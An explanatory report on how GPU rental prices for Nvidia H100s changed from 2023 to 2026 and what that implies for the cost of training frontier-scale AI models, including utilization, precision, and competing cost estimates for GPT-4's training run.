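# The fall in GPU rental prices in 2024–2025 and what it costs to train a frontier-scale AI model

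## How an hourly GPU price becomes the cost of a training run

Training a large AI model means feeding it trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and it runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many such operations at once. The main training chip in 2023 and 2024 was the H100, which Nvidia (2022) introduced as its ninth-generation data-centre GPU, built on a design called Hopper.

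Many developers rent these chips instead of buying them. A cloud company fills a data centre with servers, typically eight H100s in each, and rents them to customers over a network. It charges by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. Some sellers are hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Others are neoclouds, newer companies whose main business is renting out GPUs.

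The rent for an H100 is usually said to have fallen from about $8 an hour in 2023 to about $2 in 2025, then risen to about $3 by late 2026. The comparison between 2023 and 2025 mixes different kinds of rent, so it doesn't establish that training became four times cheaper. Calculating the cost of a run also requires the number of GPU-hours it takes. Here, "run" means the final training run, which produces the released model.

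### Why one chip has several prices

An on-demand price is the rate for renting by the hour with no commitment. A spot price varies and is normally lower, but the provider can take the capacity back, so it suits jobs that can stop and restart at any moment. A contract price is a rate agreed for a fixed term, often one year with part of the money paid in advance. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, most rentals are contracts of six months or longer, at prices that the two sides negotiate privately and seldom publish.

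These prices can differ widely. The table below gives four rates for an H100, all from within five months of 2026. Two come from Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price*, a third-party listing of what Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, charges for a server of eight H100s. The third comes from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, the price list for short reservations. The last comes from the price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* and covers the middle half of the contract prices in the firm's survey.

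| Terms | Date | Price per H100-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, on demand | April 2026 | $6.88 | Holori |
| Amazon, short reservation in a US region, paid in full in advance | August 2026 | $5.19 | AWS |
| Amazon, one-year commitment to one family of servers | April 2026 | $4.33 | Holori |
| Negotiated one-year contract, typically 25% prepaid | April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | SemiAnalysis |

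Differences in customer commitment explain a good part of the spread in prices. With on-demand rental, the provider bears the risk that the customer leaves and the GPUs sit idle. A one-year contract moves that risk to the customer, who gets a lower rate in return. Long contracts also help neoclouds borrow, since lenders can count on the income. Prepayment similarly acts as a loan from the customer to the provider.

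Negotiation can also bring the hourly price well below the public list price, as Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found when they asked cloud providers for custom quotes for *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024). They therefore used the list price for a three-year commitment as their default, even for developers who commit for less time. In October 2026, an index of neocloud deals put H100 rentals at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate that week was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The two samples cover different sellers, so the gap does not reflect discounts alone.

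List prices also lag behind demand. Providers tend to leave on-demand prices unchanged for long stretches, so a change in demand first affects how many machines are free. SemiAnalysis marks on-demand H100s as sold out in April 2026, the same month Amazon listed them at $6.88. The spot discount isn't guaranteed either. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026 customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for spot access to the B200, a chip from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. A few months later, Amazon's prepaid reservations for the B200 cost $12.36 an hour.

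H100s rented on identical terms can also differ in how quickly they communicate with each other. The chips in a large training run exchange results constantly, so slow connections leave them waiting. To reduce this problem, Amazon's reservations place machines close together on fast networking, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, warns that scattering a job at random across a 512-GPU cluster can make it take two to three times as long. At $2 per GPU-hour, a job slowed that much costs as much as the same job at $4 to $6 in a well-connected cluster.

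The hardware also varies. Nvidia sells the H100 in a server version, the SXM, and a plug-in version, the NVL, whose peak speed at 16-bit arithmetic is about 16% lower. Price reporters have begun to separate such cases. *Launch of "SMM Southeast Asia Compute Rental Retail Price"* (Shanghai Metals Market, 2026) announced a separate price for each combination of hardware form, country and commitment. Quality of service is harder to specify in a price listing. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) rated GPU clouds on networking, storage, monitoring, support and security, among other things, and the hourly rate covers all of these.

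Cluster size matters because a frontier-scale run needs thousands of connected chips at once. In early 2026, when SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or the closely related H200s, half of the providers it asked had none left. AI laboratories sign four- and five-year deals for clusters of 24,000 chips or more and influence how those clusters are designed. The price of a single H100 on an online marketplace is a weak guide to the price of either kind of deal.

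### The cost formula

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, measured in FLOP. Most language models need about six operations per parameter per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and that the correction that follows takes about four more operations. A smaller term, for the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, grows with the length of the text. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 2.4 trillion tokens needs about 10^24 FLOP.

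The calculation also needs the chip's speed. Nvidia lists the SXM version of the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training. That figure assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the speed when a set share of the numbers are zeros and the chip can skip them. Ordinary training uses dense arithmetic, which doesn't skip zeros, so the relevant peak is half as high, about 989 trillion. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a report on Turkish legal language models, and *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and search, both measure their H100s against the dense figure. Using the sparse figure with all other inputs unchanged would wrongly halve the estimated cost.

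No training run reaches the peak. The share that it does reach is its utilization, or MFU (model FLOPs utilization). At 40%, an H100 completes about 396 trillion useful operations per second. An hour has 3,600 seconds, which makes about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour. All the training costs in the sections that follow rest on this rate. The whole calculation is:

cost = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × hourly price

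The terms before the last multiplication sign give the number of GPU-hours. Cottier and colleagues estimated costs from cloud rents in the same way, multiplying chip-hours by a price per chip-hour. Where a developer had not published its chip-hours, they calculated them from FLOP and achieved speed. They warn that the method overstates the cost for developers that own their chips or have private deals. On average, it gave figures about twice as high as an estimate based on hardware and energy costs. Rent is the actual cost for a newcomer, meaning an organisation that owns no large GPU fleet and must rent at market prices.

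At 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, the run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 0.7 million GPU-hours, or 29 days on 1,000 H100s. That costs $1.4 million at $2 an hour. At Amazon's April 2026 on-demand rate for H100s, it would cost $4.8 million. The formula leaves out experiments, failed runs, staff, data, storage and time when rented machines are idle.

Idle hours are a problem for newcomers because the cheapest rates come with the longest commitments. A one-year contract for 1,000 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour costs $17.5 million, and the run would use 8% of the hours. A 25% prepayment alone is $4.4 million, about three times the cost of the run. The $1.4 million figure is therefore right for a developer that can use the chips for other work during the remaining eleven months or pass them on to someone else. A developer with no other use for them would often find a short reservation cheaper, even at a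 much higher hourly rate.

### How much of the peak a run achieves

Cost is inversely proportional to utilization, so a wrong guess about utilization distorts the estimate as much as a wrong price. The following table applies different assumptions to the same run of 10^24 FLOP at $2 per GPU-hour.

| Assumption | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 30% utilization | 936,000 | $1.9 million |
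| 16-bit, 40% utilization | 702,000 | $1.4 million |
| 16-bit, 50% utilization | 562,000 | $1.1 million |
| 8-bit, 1.5 times the speed of the 40% case | 468,000 | $0.9 million |
| 8-bit, twice the speed of the 40% case | 351,000 | $0.7 million |

Developers calculate their own utilization figures by multiplying the tokens their cluster processes per second by the estimated FLOP per token, then dividing by the chips' theoretical peak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a target above 40% and cites 46% for PaLM, a large Google model trained on 6,144 of Google's own chips. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models trained on H100s, gives 9.06 × 10^21 FLOP and 5,682 GPU-hours for its five training runs, or about 45% utilization. Assuming 40% would have overestimated the project's GPU-hours by 12%. Those runs used only four chips, however, and had little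 of the communication that slows a large cluster.

Other recent figures are much lower. *Mecellem Models* gives a median of around 20% for two small models, one of which trained on as many as 400 H100s. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) measured 320 trillion operations per second per H100, or 32% of the peak, in 16-bit training of Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open model. Nvidia's own engineers had tuned these benchmark runs.

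Some of the difference comes from the model's design. A mixture-of-experts model consists of many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. This reduces the arithmetic per token, but the chips must pass tokens to and from the right sub-networks, and each multiplication is smaller. In Nvidia's measurements, matrix multiplication took about 70% of running time for Llama 3 405B, a conventional model, and less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model.

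Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the most detailed recent account, describes training a mixture-of-experts model for 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300s, Blackwell-generation chips newer than the H100. Utilization was 21% in steady running but averaged 18% because speed recovered only gradually after each interruption. At 18%, a GB300 delivers about 405 trillion operations per second, only slightly more than an H100 at 40%. The GB300's peak speed is 2.3 times the H100's, but low utilization cancelled nearly all of that advantage in this run.

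Reflection AI also found that 77% of the calendar time went into steps that the final model kept. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times, and a typical restart took about an hour, including the slow return to full speed. Engineers raised the productive share to 92% for the last fifth of the run. A renter pays for the unproductive hours too. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), a study of how to plan training on a given cluster, accounts for them by dividing the FLOP by the productive share of time as well as by utilization. The simpler formula has no separate term for that share, so its 40% utilization must be an average over all billed hours. A run with a productive share of 77% would need 52% utilization during its productive hours to reach that average.

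So 40% is a reasonable figure for an experienced team training a conventional model on well-connected H100s, but it is probably optimistic for a newcomer's first large run or for a mixture-of-experts model. Every cost would be twice as high at 20% as at 40%.

### What 8-bit arithmetic changes

A chip can work faster if it stores each number in fewer bits. On the H100, 8-bit numbers take half the memory of 16-bit numbers and double the peak speed, to about 1,979 trillion dense operations per second. But rounding errors can build up and make training fail. *ZGCM-1* needed an additional technique to suppress extreme values before 8-bit training was stable. Its main run then sustained 585 trillion operations per second per H100, about 60% of the 16-bit peak but only 30% of the 8-bit peak. *ZGCM-1* attributes a gain of about 1.5 times to the 8-bit set-up and the software around it.

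Larger models have shown smaller gains. Nvidia reached 368 trillion operations per second per GPU with 8-bit training of DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 H100s, which is less than the 396 trillion that the 40% assumption gives for 16-bit training. Nvidia also tested the same models at both precisions on the Blackwell-generation GB200, and 8-bit training was about 1.2 times as fast. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 6,144 GPUs in which engineers sometimes had to switch from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic to 16-bit alone. The speed per chip stayed roughly the same, but reported utilization rose, only because it was calculated against the lower 16-bit peak. A utilization figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the precision used.

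On this evidence, 8-bit training cuts the cost of a run by between zero and a third, and no large run has yet achieved the halving implied by the specification sheet. The 16-bit rate of 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour is therefore a fair basis for estimating the cost of large runs at either precision.

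## 2023: scarce H100s at up to $8 an hour

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and cloud companies began offering H100s a few months later. Start-ups wanted to train competing models, investors were eager to fund them, and nearly all the start-ups wanted H100s. According to *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023), a market guide that draws on conversations with cloud executives and AI founders, the H100 was about 2.3 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, in 16-bit training and cost only 1.5 to 2 times as much. Founders also wanted speed because they hoped to have a trained model to show investors before the next funding round.

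### Why there were too few chips

In August 2023 Pascal estimated that AI laboratories and cloud companies would probably want about 432,000 H100s in total, worth some $15 billion. Nvidia's whole data-centre business had taken in $4.28 billion in the quarter to April. The estimate was a guess, as Pascal says, and it counted some chips twice, once for the cloud company and once for the customer renting them. The shortage also increased demand, because companies that feared missing out ordered chips before they needed them.

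The bottleneck was CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) packaging, which joins the processor to its memory on a shared base. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, could produce enough of the silicon itself. Charlie Boyle, an Nvidia vice-president, gave this explanation in August 2023 (TrendForce, *AI GPU Bottleneck Explained*, 2023). In September, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that packaging capacity would stay short for about a year and a half (Shilov, *TSMC*, 2023). Orders for packaging had tripled, and TSMC could meet about 80% of demand (Wccftech, *NVIDIA's AI GPU Shortage Could Last Till 2025 Due To Supply Constraints*).

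Memory was another weak point. Only SK Hynix was shipping the H100's type of memory in volume, according to 3D InCites' *IFTLE 563* (2023). Pascal estimated that an H100 took about six months to make, so a decision in the spring to produce more could not help renters until the autumn.

Renters therefore had to wait. According to Pascal, a start-up that ordered 5,000 H100s in August 2023 could expect to get access to 2,000 to 4,000 of them after four or five months and to the rest after about six. Buyers of the chips waited longer. The bank UBS put their delay at 8 to 11 months before it eased to three or four, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs eases to three to four months*. Microsoft and Google had effectively run out of H100s for anyone who wanted hundreds or thousands, and Amazon almost had, although AWS (2023) had opened its H100 servers to general use only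 on 26 July. In VentureBeat's *Nvidia GPU shortage is top gossip of Silicon Valley*, Boyle attributed much of the shortage at cloud companies to capacity they had sold in advance.

Nvidia decided how many chips each cloud company received and wanted to know who the final customer would be. It favoured well-known names and start-ups with strong pedigrees, though larger orders with more cash upfront also helped. CoreWeave, a neocloud in which Nvidia had invested, received more H100s than Google's cloud did. Pascal notes that Nvidia could have raised its prices until demand matched supply, but raised them only somewhat. Much of the scarcity therefore took the form of long waits, long commitments and large prepayments, so the hourly rent reflects only part of it.

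### Where the $8 figure comes from

The claim that H100s cost $8 an hour appears in *$2 H100s* (Cheah, 2024), an article published on 11 October 2024. Eugene Cheah, a co-founder of Featherless.AI, which runs open models for paying customers, writes that H100 rents started at about $4.70 an hour "but were going for over $8". The article doesn't name a provider, give the rental terms or cite any data. Cheah answered readers' questions on Hacker News, a technology forum, but nobody in the long discussion there gave a source for the $8 either.

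Some of the article's other numbers are imprecise. Cheah writes that after the first year and a half, a rented H100 brought in more than $100,000 a year. A chip rented around the clock earns about $41,000 a year at $4.70 an hour, and $70,000 even at $8. The article is useful evidence of the market's mood and the terms sellers demanded, but the $8 price needs support from another source.

A few other prices make it plausible that some buyers were quoted $8 an hour. An older, undated price list from CoreWeave has the server version of the H100 at $4.76 an hour, very close to Cheah's usual price. But that covers only the GPU, and CoreWeave charged separately for processor cores and ordinary memory. A customer who took the maximum of both for each GPU would have paid $6.52 an hour. One buyer told Pascal that Oracle had quoted nearly $4 an hour for an A100, about twice Google's quote for the same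 chip and commitment. If an H100 cost 1.5 to 2 times as much as an A100, the equivalent Oracle quote would have been roughly $6 to $8.

In 2023, Amazon's public on-demand price for a server of eight H100s was $98.32 an hour, or $12.29 per chip, according to The Register's *Voltage Park plans to lease $500M worth of Nvidia H100s*. The $8 rate was about a third lower than Amazon's but well above what neoclouds usually charged.

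### Who paid which price

The table compares Cheah's figures with other prices from the period. The rates for Voltage Park, then a new neocloud, come from *More Cloud GPUs on the Way*. The December 2023 estimates come from *GPU Cloud Economics Explained* (Patel and Nishball, 2023), published by SemiAnalysis. The composite and the contract ranges come from SemiAnalysis' price history.

| Terms | Date | Price per H100-hour | Source |
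|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, on demand | Late 2023 | $12.29 | The Register |
| Amazon, three-year commitment | Late 2023 | $5.40 | The Register |
| Peak, terms not given | 2023, recalled in October 2024 | Over $8 | Cheah |
| Usual starting price, terms not given | 2023, recalled in October 2024 | About $4.70 | Cheah |
| Composite of many kinds of price | Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | SemiAnalysis |
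| One-year contract, typically 25% prepaid | First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | SemiAnalysis |
| One-year contract, typically 25% prepaid | Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | SemiAnalysis |
| Deals with "desperate" buyers | December 2023 | Over $3 | Patel and Nishball |
| Best deals | December 2023 | About $2 | Patel and Nishball |
| Voltage Park, lowest rate for a single chip | Late 2023 | $1.89 | *More Cloud GPUs on the Way* |

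SemiAnalysis publishes only one column of contract prices. We can tell it covers one-year terms because the midpoints of its ranges for October 2025 and March 2026, $1.70 and $2.35, exactly match the one-year prices SemiAnalysis gave separately for those months.

The composite was more than twice the contract price because SemiAnalysis averages its contract survey with prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, and gives hyperscalers the most weight among the clouds. The exact weights are not public, but a mix of 40% Amazon's on-demand price and 60% the middle of the contract range, for example, comes to about $6.70. The composite could therefore have been $6.62 even if very few customers paid close to that.

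Companies that rented from a hyperscaler without a commitment paid the highest rates. Amazon's prices were probably typical of hyperscalers. According to IntuitionLabs' *Cloud GPU Rental Prices Comparison* (2026), Microsoft still listed eight H100s at $98.32 an hour in 2026, exactly Amazon's 2023 price, and Google listed them at $88.49. A reader who commented on Cheah's article at Latent Space also put all three above $10 an hour per GPU on demand. Patel and Nishball explain in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (2024) that hyperscalers could charge this much because many businesses already kept their data and software with them. A business that needed a few GPUs next to its existing systems might accept the premium, but it would have ruined a start-up with a large model to train.

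Most start-ups with large training jobs signed contracts with neoclouds instead. Pascal describes typical deals of $10–50 million over three years for a few hundred to a few thousand H100s. Over three years, $10 million rents 95 chips at $4 an hour or 190 at $2, and $50 million rents 476 or 951. Pascal's ranges are rough, but they fit hourly prices of $2 to $3 much better than Cheah's $4.70, let alone $8.

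San Francisco Compute, a start-up that rented out clusters for short periods, wrote in the undated *Bay Bridge* that every other provider required at least a year's commitment for 1,024 connected H100s. That commitment cost about $25 million, or $2.79 per GPU-hour, which is within SemiAnalysis' range. San Francisco Compute would rent the same number for one month for $2.5 million, or about $3.34 per GPU-hour. The run of 10^24 FLOP from the previous section would just fit into that month, at a tenth of the cost of the year's contract.

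Some H100s were cheap even without a commitment. An undated list, *H100 GPU Cloud Availability and Pricing*, shows the neocloud Lambda cutting its on-demand rate from $2.40 to $1.99 an hour. But such offers covered only small numbers of chips. Voltage Park rented at most eight by the hour, and a customer who wanted more than 248 had to take a year-long lease. FluidStack, also on the list, would rent out ten without a sales call. These offers suited a researcher adjusting an existing model but were too small for a newcomer planning a frontier-scale run.

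In July 2023 San Francisco Compute's founders tried to close this gap. They first planned for several start-ups to buy one cluster together and take turns using all of it (Gajewski and Conrad, 2023). By the end of the month they were advertising 512 H100s at under $2 an hour each (flaque, 2023, *Show HN*). A customer could rent 128 chips for a week for at most $43,000. But even all 512 chips were far too few for a frontier-scale run.

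At most, then, $8 an hour was what some buyers paid for scarce chips, on terms nobody recorded. Developers who could sign for a year paid about $3, which is the figure to compare with later contract prices. The 10^24 FLOP run would cost $5.6 million at $8 an hour and $2.1 million at $3.

### Why new providers rushed in

Even at $3, renting out H100s looked very profitable. According to Cheah, Nvidia projected in its marketing that H100s would rent for $4 an hour over four years. At that rate, a chip that was never idle would bring in about $140,000. Cheah puts the cost of setting one up in a data centre at $50,000 or more, before electricity and cooling.

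Server prices support the set-up figure. Pascal reported $300,000–380,000 for an eight-H100 server from a manufacturer such as Dell or Supermicro, and $460,000 for Nvidia's own model with the required support. That is between $37,500 and $57,500 per chip, and a large cluster also needs networking between its servers. The $4 projection is harder to check, since Cheah does not cite an Nvidia document. The investor Tunguz (2024) quotes a similar pitch from 2024, in which Nvidia promised $7 of revenue over four years for every dollar a company spent on servers with the newer H200. But that revenue was to come from selling a model's output, not from renting out the chips.

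At $4.70 an hour, a provider would earn back $50,000 in under 15 months if the chip was always rented. Cheah's estimate of less than 18 months allows for the chip being idle about a fifth of the time. At $3 an hour, earning back the $50,000 would take about 23 months of continuous rental. Electricity and cooling costs would lengthen all of these periods.

Patel and Nishball estimated costs for a fairly inefficient operator that borrowed at 13% interest. An eight-H100 server would cost it $7,025 a month in capital and $1,871 in hosting, or about $1.52 per GPU-hour. At a rent of $3 an hour, roughly half of the income was profit, and even the best deals, at around $2, left a margin of about a quarter. Patel and Nishball add that some of their simplified assumptions did not match the real hosting market, so the margins are only a rough guide.

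The same breakdown shows why newcomers could compete with Amazon and Google. Hosting, which includes power, cooling and space, made up 42% of the monthly cost of an ordinary server but only 21% for a GPU server. Hyperscalers run the most efficient data centres, but that advantage shrinks when most of the cost is Nvidia's chips. GPU customers also needed far less software than ordinary cloud customers. A new provider mainly needed capital and an allocation from Nvidia. By December 2023, Patel and Nishball had received proposals from more than a dozen companies seeking money for GPU clouds. Voltage Park, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Jed McCaleb, planned to lease out $500 million worth of H100s.

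Providers' main risk was that rents would fall before they had recovered the cost of their chips. Some older companies had been through such a fall after the cryptocurrency boom, when miners had bought up GPUs. In 2023 these companies pushed customers to sign for three to five years at $4 an hour or more, with 50–100% of the money upfront, according to Cheah. Three years at $4 an hour comes to about $105,000 per chip, so a 50% prepayment of about $52,500 covered the whole set-up cost.

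These terms were much harsher than those of the one-year contracts in SemiAnalysis' survey, which typically required a 25% prepayment. Longer contracts usually come with a discount, but some start-ups agreed to pay more for them to get early access to a new cluster. Cheah says makers of image-generation models were especially likely to do so. The contracts moved the risk of falling rents from the provider to the customer. A start-up that finished its model in six months, or gave up on it, still had years of H100 time left on its contract, and in 2024 many such start-ups began to resell it.

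## What GPT-4's training run cost, and its price on rented H100s

Many of the start-ups that rushed to get H100s in 2023 hoped to catch up with OpenAI, which had released GPT-4 in March of that year. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on A100s, the generation before the H100. It did not publish the run's cost or its size in FLOP, but outsiders have estimated both. With the size estimate, the standard formula gives a rough price for the same run at any H100 rental rate.

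### How large the run was

The most detailed account of GPT-4's training run came from SemiAnalysis in July 2023. Patel and Wong (2023) pieced together *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* from unnamed sources. The article was for paying subscribers, but a copy of the full text appeared on GitHub the next day, and The Decoder reported the main figures in *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked*.

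According to Patel and Wong, the run took about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP on roughly 25,000 A100s, lasted 90 to 100 days and achieved 32–36% utilization. They attribute the low utilization partly to frequent failures, which forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model. They suspect that slow connections between parts of the cluster also reduced utilization.

These figures are consistent. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 34% utilization, 25,000 of them complete about 2.65 × 10^18 operations per second, or 2.18 × 10^25 FLOP over 95 days.

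Estimating the training compute from the model's design gives nearly the same number. Patel and Wong describe a mixture-of-experts model that has about 1.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 277 billion for each token: two experts of 111 billion each, and 55 billion that all tokens share. They report that OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens, counting two passes over the text and four over the code. At six operations per parameter per token, that makes 2.16 × 10^25 FLOP. The agreement doesn't confirm the account, because all the inputs come from one article and Patel and Wong may have calculated some of them from the others.

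Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It calculated this from the hardware and the training time, and labels the result "low-precision". *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives Epoch's training time as 90 to 100 days, the same as Patel and Wong's, so the two estimates are probably not independent.

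Another check, though a weak one, comes from OpenAI's competitor Inflection, which reported that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Inflection had given for the model's predecessor. That would put GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP or more, but Inflection may not have known OpenAI's true figure either. The prices below use 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and each would be 19% higher at 2.5 × 10^25.

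### What the published cost figures cover

Published cost figures for GPT-4 range from $40 million to $800 million, mainly because they measure different things. The table draws on Patel and Wong, Cottier and colleagues, and three other sources: Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), an annual survey of the field; *Report on frontier model training*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum; and a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quoted in Fortune (2024).

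| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Loss in the hardware's value during the final run, plus electricity | Cottier and colleagues |
| About $60 million | Rent for the final run, with a commitment much longer than the run | *Report on frontier model training* |
| $63 million | Rent for the final run at about $1 per A100-hour | Patel and Wong |
| $78 million | Rent for the final run at cloud prices | Stanford HAI |
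| "More than" $100 million | Not stated | Altman, in Fortune |
| About $500 million | Total investment needed to produce the model | *Report on frontier model training* |
| $800 million | Purchase of the whole cluster | Cottier and colleagues |

Patel and Wong's estimate of $63 million is slightly higher than their own inputs imply. Running 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days takes 54–60 million A100-hours, which cost $54–60 million at $1 an hour. The difference is small compared with the cost of what they left out, which was experiments, failed runs, data, staff and the later stage of training on human feedback. They wrote that these omissions made the true cost much higher.

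Stanford HAI estimates that GPT-4's training run cost $78,352,034, though nobody outside OpenAI and its partners knows the inputs well enough to be precise to the dollar. If the run used 54–60 million A100-hours, the estimate implies a rental price of $1.31–1.45 per A100-hour. Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman led the research behind this estimate, and the rental estimates in their later paper come from the same research, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

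Altman's figure is the only one from OpenAI. Fortune calls it vague, and Stanford HAI repeats it with a link to a Wired report but doesn't say what it includes. It is higher than all three rental estimates for the final run, but it would be consistent with the cost of developing the whole model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning bring a model's total compute to about 2.2 times that of the final run, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 4. For GPT-4, this raises the hardware cost to $90 million. Hardware made up 47–64% of development costs in the four models they examined, and staff costs made up most of the rest. Those shares would put GPT-4's development cost at roughly $140–190 million.

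### Two ways to cost the same run

Cottier and colleagues prefer to cost a run by the value that the hardware loses while the run is using it. This is the amortized cost. They start from the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking, then assume that the value falls by about 28% a year, the pace at which newer chips offered more performance for the money. The formula is:

amortized cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

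A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the continuous annual rate of decline. The cost of electricity is added separately.

The method gives a cost of $40 million for GPT-4's training run, which used 25,000 chips for 95 days. The cluster cost $800 million, or $32,000 per chip. Training finished in August 2022, so it began around May, about 21 months after the first A100s would have reached buyers. By then the cluster was worth about $455 million. It lost about 8% of that value, or $38 million, over the 95 days, and electricity makes up the rest of the total.

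The second method uses the standard formula, chip-hours times rent. For the rent, Cottier and colleagues looked for the price that the most likely provider (Microsoft, in OpenAI's case) charged for the chip around the time the developer would have obtained it. They note in a summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), that cloud providers charge a flat rate that includes electricity and networking.

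For GPT-4, the amortized method gives about $0.70 per A100-hour, half of what the rental method implies. One reason is that the amortized figure omits interest and the data-centre's building, staff and maintenance. A cloud company's rent has to cover all of these, plus a profit and the hours when nobody rents the chips. The amortized method also counts only 95 days of the cluster's life toward the run, assuming the owner has good uses for the rest. OpenAI's $40 million would therefore be the cost to a company that had already raised the $800 million to buy the cluster.

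The gap between amortized and rental estimates is much wider for developers that make their own chips. Cottier and colleagues estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million by the amortized method, while Stanford HAI's rental figure is $191 million. Google trained the model on its own processors, which they value at about $5,000 each, far below the price of an Nvidia chip. GPT-4 therefore cost more than Gemini Ultra by the amortized method but much less by the rental method.

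Cottier and colleagues could test their methods on only two models whose developers had disclosed both the hardware and the cost. The rental method underestimated the cost of OPT-175B and overestimated that of BLOOM, while the amortized method underestimated both. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortized method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open research model, the final run's share of the grant was about $1.2 million, compared with estimates of $2.0 million by the rental method and $0.8 million by the amortized method. Neither method is precise. The paper's 90% range for an amortized estimate on GPUs runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central figure, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4.

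The assumed loss of value looks reasonable in hindsight, and even a little steep. One-year H100 contracts fell from a midpoint of $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, or about 21% a year. A decline of 28% a year would have taken them to about $1.36. Rents are only a rough guide to what a used chip is worth, but they don't suggest that the amortized method understated owners' costs by assuming too little depreciation.

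A newcomer pays the rental price, which covers the cloud company's interest, buildings and profit. OpenAI was somewhere between an owner and a newcomer. According to Epoch AI, it still owned little computing hardware in 2024 and relied on Microsoft's data centres. Patel and Wong say their $63 million figure also assumes a partner willing to buy the chips, build the data centre and rent both out. The price Microsoft charged OpenAI for the GPT-4 run is not public.

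### How fast training costs have grown

The two methods' estimates are much closer for the trend. Cottier and colleagues studied models that were among the ten largest by compute at release. From 2016 to the end of 2023, the cost of training such a model grew by a factor of 2.4 a year by the amortized method (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9) and 2.5 a year by rental prices (2.1 to 3.1). If costs grew from GPT-4's $40 million by a factor of 2.4 a year, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

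Training costs have since grown more slowly, at least among the models with published estimates. The writer Dror Poleg tracks the costliest run in Epoch's database, and by July 2026 its cost was about ten times that of GPT-4's run. That is growth of about 2.0 times a year and implies a record of around $400 million in amortized cost. At the earlier rate, the cost would have grown about 18 times. Epoch has cost estimates for only some models, so a more expensive run may be missing.

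Cost estimates for later models are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per GPU per hour, which Epoch treats as the general market rate, that run would have cost between $173 million and $792 million, about two to ten times Stanford HAI's rental figure for GPT-4.

Training runs on the scale of GPT-4's have become ordinary for the largest companies. Lee calculated in December 2025 that a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs in a month. But a run of that size is still a large expense for an organisation that has to rent its GPUs.

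### The price on rented H100s

Performing 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 14.7 million H100-hours at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision. The table shows what those hours cost at the main rental prices quoted for 2023 to 2025.

| Price per H100-hour | Kind of price | Date | Cost of a GPT-4-scale run | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8.00 | Reported peak, terms not given | 2023 | $118 million | Cheah |
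| $4.70 | Usual starting price, terms not given | 2023 | $69 million | Cheah |
| $3.05 | One-year contract, midpoint of range | First half of 2023 | $45 million | SemiAnalysis |
| $2.00 | General market rate, terms not given | 2024 | $29 million | Epoch AI |
| $1.70 | One-year contract, lowest point | October 2025 | $25 million | SemiAnalysis |

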